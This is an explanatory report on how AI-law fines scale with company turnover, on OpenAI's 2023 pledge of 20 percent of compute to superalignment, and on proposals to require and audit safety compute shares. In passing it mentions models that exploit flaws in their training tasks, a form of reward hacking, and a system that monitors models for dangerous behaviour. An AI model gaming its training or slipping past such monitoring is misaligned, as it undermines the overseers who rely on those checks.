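The EU's AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover (a company's sales) or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3 percent | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €0.3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
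| €100 billion | €3 billion | €3 billion |

A company gains nothing by keeping its turnover just below €500 million, because the maximum fine doesn't jump there, and cutting turnover further doesn't reduce it. In the United States, SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation whatever the company's size, while the FRONTIER Act would allow $1 million per violation per day.

The maximum fine for a large group depends on which companies' turnover counts. EU competition law caps fines at 10 percent of worldwide turnover, and it treats a parent and the subsidiaries it actually directs as one "undertaking". If a parent owns all or nearly all of a subsidiary, the Commission presumes that the parent directs it. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice upheld Goldman Sachs' joint liability for a cartel fine on the cable maker Prysmian, which a Goldman fund had bought. The liability covered a period after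 Prysmian's stock-market listing, when the fund held only about a third of the shares but still had influence over the board.

If a fine attaches to a single legal entity, a firm can escape it by reorganising. After Germany's competition authority fined a group of sausage makers in 2014, several of them reorganised so that the fined companies ceased to exist, and about €238 million of fines lapsed. Germany changed its law in 2017 so that parent and successor companies could be made to pay.

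The AI Act is less clear than competition law about whose turnover counts. Its general article on fines uses "undertaking" without defining it, and its article on general-purpose models refers only to the provider's own worldwide turnover. Suppose a lab sells its models only to its parent, for €200 million a year, and the group's turnover is €100 billion. The maximum fine is €15 million if only the lab's sales count and €3 billion if the group's do. The Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that the maximum fine under EU data-protection law depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking, as competition law defines it. However, the preamble to the data-protection law refers to competition law, and the AI Act's does not. The Commission has not yet fined a model provider, so no court has had to decide whose turnover counts under the AI Act.

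If the maximum fine is a percentage of the whole group's turnover, a company can do little to lower it. Moving the lab abroad doesn't help, because the percentage applies to worldwide turnover. A group with €100 billion of turnover would have to sell businesses that bring in half of that to halve its maximum fine, and under competition law a parent that sells a subsidiary can still be liable for infringements the subsidiary committed while the parent directed it.

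For most breaches of the AI Act, the maximum fine for a small or medium-sized company is the lower of the two amounts. The EU generally counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. To the company's own turnover it adds all of a majority owner's turnover, and a proportional share of the turnover of a company that owns 25 to 50 percent. A start-up with €10 million of turnover and a 30 percent shareholder with €1 billion therefore has a combined turnover of €310 million and usually doesn't qualify. California's rule would count either all of the shareholder's revenue or none of it.

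Under this wording, a lab with 100 staff, no turnover and €2 billion in cash can count as a small or medium-sized company, because it meets the staff and turnover tests despite its balance sheet. On a literal reading, its maximum fine for most breaches would be 3 percent of its turnover, which is zero. The article on general-purpose models has no such concession, so the same lab could be fined up to €15 million under it, which is 0.75 percent of its cash.

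## Shares of compute promised to AI safety

Revenue and spending tests determine which labs a law covers, but they don't set how much computing power a covered lab must devote to safety. The best-known promise to devote a share came from OpenAI, which in July 2023 pledged 20 percent of a compute total to "superalignment", its name for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Because such a pledge sets a minimum, a smaller denominator makes it easier for a lab to meet, as it does for a bank under a capital requirement. The wording of OpenAI's pledge kept the denominator from growing, so the company had no need to reduce it.

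### A denominator fixed in July 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The words "to date" limit the denominator to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Compute it secured later did not increase the amount promised to safety, so the pledge worked as a fixed quantity.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute OpenAI used at the end of each year. The table uses the end-of-2023 estimate in place of a July figure, which probably overstates the promised amount slightly.

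| End of year | OpenAI's compute, in H100-equivalents | 20% of the 2023 total | Share of that year's total | 20% of that year's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 20,600 | 20% | 20,600 |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 20,600 | 5.3% | 77,200 |
| 2025 | 1,743,000 | 20,600 | 1.2% | 348,600 |

By the end of 2025, the promised amount had fallen to 2.1 percent of the total measured in electrical power, which rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. OpenAI has committed to spending about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. If its number of chips also triples, the promised amount will be about 0.4 percent of the total by the end of 2026.

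"Secured" could also cover compute that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If by July 2023 it had already signed contracts for everything it was using at the end of 2024, the promised amount would be 77,200 H100-equivalents, or 4.4 percent of its total at the end of 2025.

The phrase "over the next four years" is just as vague. In a Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) quotes a source who said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth. Based on the 2023 total, the team would have 20,600 H100-equivalents every year under the first reading and 5,150 under the second. Under the third, it might have 1,030 for three years and 17,510 in the last. OpenAI could then miss the target every year until mid-2026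 and still claim to be on schedule, since the four years end in July 2027.

Many readers missed the words "to date" in OpenAI's pledge. The South China Morning Post described it as 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", and US senators later asked about 20 percent of the company's computing resources. Most people would read either phrase as a share that grows with the company.

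### Refused requests for chips

OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team of about 25 people in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's compute came from a budget that the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned down the superalignment team's requests.

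Kahn's anonymous sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), a former employee, told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

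In April 2026 a New Yorker investigation reported that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. Growth in the denominator can't explain this shortfall, because the promised amount was still more than 5 percent of OpenAI's total while the team worked, between July 2023 and May 2024. By the end of 2025 that share had fallen close to what the team reportedly got.

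None of this strictly proves that OpenAI broke its promise. In its announcement, OpenAI promised compute for the problem of superintelligence alignment. It called the new team its "chief" bet on the problem but said many other teams would contribute, so compute used elsewhere in the company could count. On the reading that gives OpenAI the most time, the deadline has not passed. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly thanked Leike and said the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model.

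### From superalignment to safety across the company

Senators asked OpenAI in a letter whether it would honour the 20 percent commitment (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied that it would (NDTV, 2024). He added in his letter that OpenAI had always intended the compute for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. Altman repeated this in a post the next day (Dataconomy, 2024).

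| Statement | What counts as the numerator | What the 20 percent is a share of | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | Superintelligence alignment, by any team | Compute secured to date | Four years |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Safety work across the company | Compute OpenAI "had secured" | "Multi-year" |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | Safety work across the company | "The computing resources", with no date | Not stated |

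The second and third versions widen the numerator. In 2023 OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of products like ChatGPT. If all safety work counts, OpenAI was already using some of the promised compute for safety before it made the promise. Suppose a lab promises 20 of its 100 units of compute, and already uses 12 on the safety of current products and 3 on superalignment. Under the first version it must give superalignment another 17 units, but under the later ones it must give safety only 5 more.

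Monitoring alone might now be enough to meet the pledge. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that watches models for dangerous behaviour during training and internal use, and that uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the activity it monitors. This 20 percent has a different denominator from the 2023 pledge. OpenAI did not say how much of its total compute it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes. If it monitored models running on 103,000 H100-equivalents, about 6 percent of its fleet at the end of 2025, the monitoring would use 20,600, the whole amount promised in 2023. Monitoring is safety work, but it is part of running today's models and does little to show how to control much smarter ones.

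### Proposals for minimum and maximum shares

In *Science* in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Unlike OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fixed amount of compute, this floor rises with the budget. It applies to research and development spending, which includes salaries as well as chips but excludes the compute that serves customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving users. If OpenAI had applied the one-third floor to its research compute, safety would have received about a sixth of its total compute. At the end of 2025, that would have been about 290,000 H100-equivalents, fourteen times the amount it pledged in 2023.

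EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, far less than a third. A single week may not be typical, and a lab that knew which week counted could schedule its safety experiments for that week.

Other proposals limit work that makes models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts such work from 66 to 20 percent of its compute and uses 51 percent to serve customers. But if the company's total compute then grew to 3.3 times its original size, 20 percent of the new total would equal the original 66 percent. OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold in two years, and at that rate a company would reach 3.3 times its original compute in about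 ten months. The cap would keep capability research about ten months behind where it would otherwise be, without stopping its growth.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to set minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can see. Together, these minimums cap everything else. If customers must get at least 50 percent and safety research at least 25 percent, at most 25 percent is left for capability research. With only a safety minimum, a lab could take the compute for safety research from its customers without reducing capability research.

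*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls for labs to commit at least 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the ECI, an index of AI capabilities on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. A capability trigger doesn't go out of date as a calendar date would, but it gives a lab a reason not to have its strongest model scored.

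None of these proposals is binding, and no law in force or bill before a legislature appears to set a minimum share for safety or a maximum share for capability research. CSIS found that many of the main frameworks include other duties, such as whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Six US companies signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026, but *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, which does not commit it to a specific number.

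### What an auditor would need

An auditor would first need a definition of safety work, and much safety work also makes a model more useful. OpenAI says it trains its most capable models to be more honest and less inclined to exploit flaws in their training tasks, and customers want both. If such a training run uses 10 units of compute and the safety measures account for one, the lab could count either one unit or all ten as safety.

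Dean and Larsen propose that companies record every job's GPU-hours, purpose, user, chip type, model and data in a database. They admit that this basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported using 20 percent for capability research could be using 26 percent.

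If the minimum share were counted in chips, a lab could meet it by giving its safety researchers its oldest ones. Suppose a lab has 80,000 H100s and 20,000 A100s, and an A100 has a little under a third of an H100's computing power. If the safety team gets all the A100s, it has 20 percent of the chips but only about 7 percent of the computing power.

The compute total also needs to be measured on a set date or, better, averaged over a period. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI rise from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2025 to 1,743,000 at the end. A 20 percent floor would be 77,200 at the start of the year and 348,600 at the end. If compute grew at a constant percentage rate, a floor based on the year's average would be about 180,000. Even a dated total can be rough. OpenAI's figure of 0.2 gigawatts for the end of 2023 looks rounded, so the true number could be anywhere from 0.15 to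 0.25, and a fifth of it would be 30 to 50 megawatts.

The auditor then has to decide whose compute counts. The Diffusion Rule counted chips by owner, which would not work here because cloud companies own nearly all the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) instead counts the compute each lab uses, but it is less clear how to count the compute for lab models that cloud companies host for their own customers. Epoch AI includes this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it and records all the revenue. It excludes the compute for the OpenAI models Microsoft hosted, because Microsoft paid for it. Epoch AI estimates that this was up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI itself used.

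A lab under a cap on capability research would want to count hosted compute in its total. If that added a quarter to OpenAI's total at the end of 2025, a 20 percent cap would rise from about 349,000 to 436,000 H100-equivalents, even though OpenAI may not be able to use Microsoft's chips for research.

Labs inside larger companies also raise the question of how to count affiliates' compute. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use compute that their parents allocate to them, and Epoch AI could not cleanly separate their work from other business, such as recommending ads. Its estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, so a 20 percent floor could be anywhere from about 200,000 to 510,000. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so an auditor would have to count each rented chip once, with the company that uses it. The auditor could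 confirm a lab's total from the cloud companies' invoices, but not what the lab did with the chips.

### Whether spending measures safety

Critics of minimum shares can object that a share of compute measures effort and is a poor measure of results. One lab could learn nothing from experiments that use a third of its compute, while another solved an important problem with 2 percent. A rule based on results would require evidence that a model is safe before the lab goes further. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar point about the company's training pause in August 2026, saying that a lab should get enough time to meet a safety bar rather than a fixed delay.

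The reply is that an auditor can count chip-hours, while nobody can yet measure the result well enough to put it in a rule. Compute also limits safety research. One of Kahn's sources said a shortage of compute had held back the superalignment team's more ambitious ideas, and OpenAI's plan depended on using "vast amounts of compute" to run an automated alignment researcher.

Gan's economic model gives some support to setting a share early. Among the rules tested, committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research will work loses little, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. In the main scenario, shifting compute from customers to safety work, with more shifted early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the risk starts lower. The model assumes that safety compute produces knowledge that reduces the danger.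 Critics doubt this assumption, so the figures can't settle the argument, but they count against the slowest schedule OpenAI's pledge could allow, which would leave most of the compute until the fourth year.
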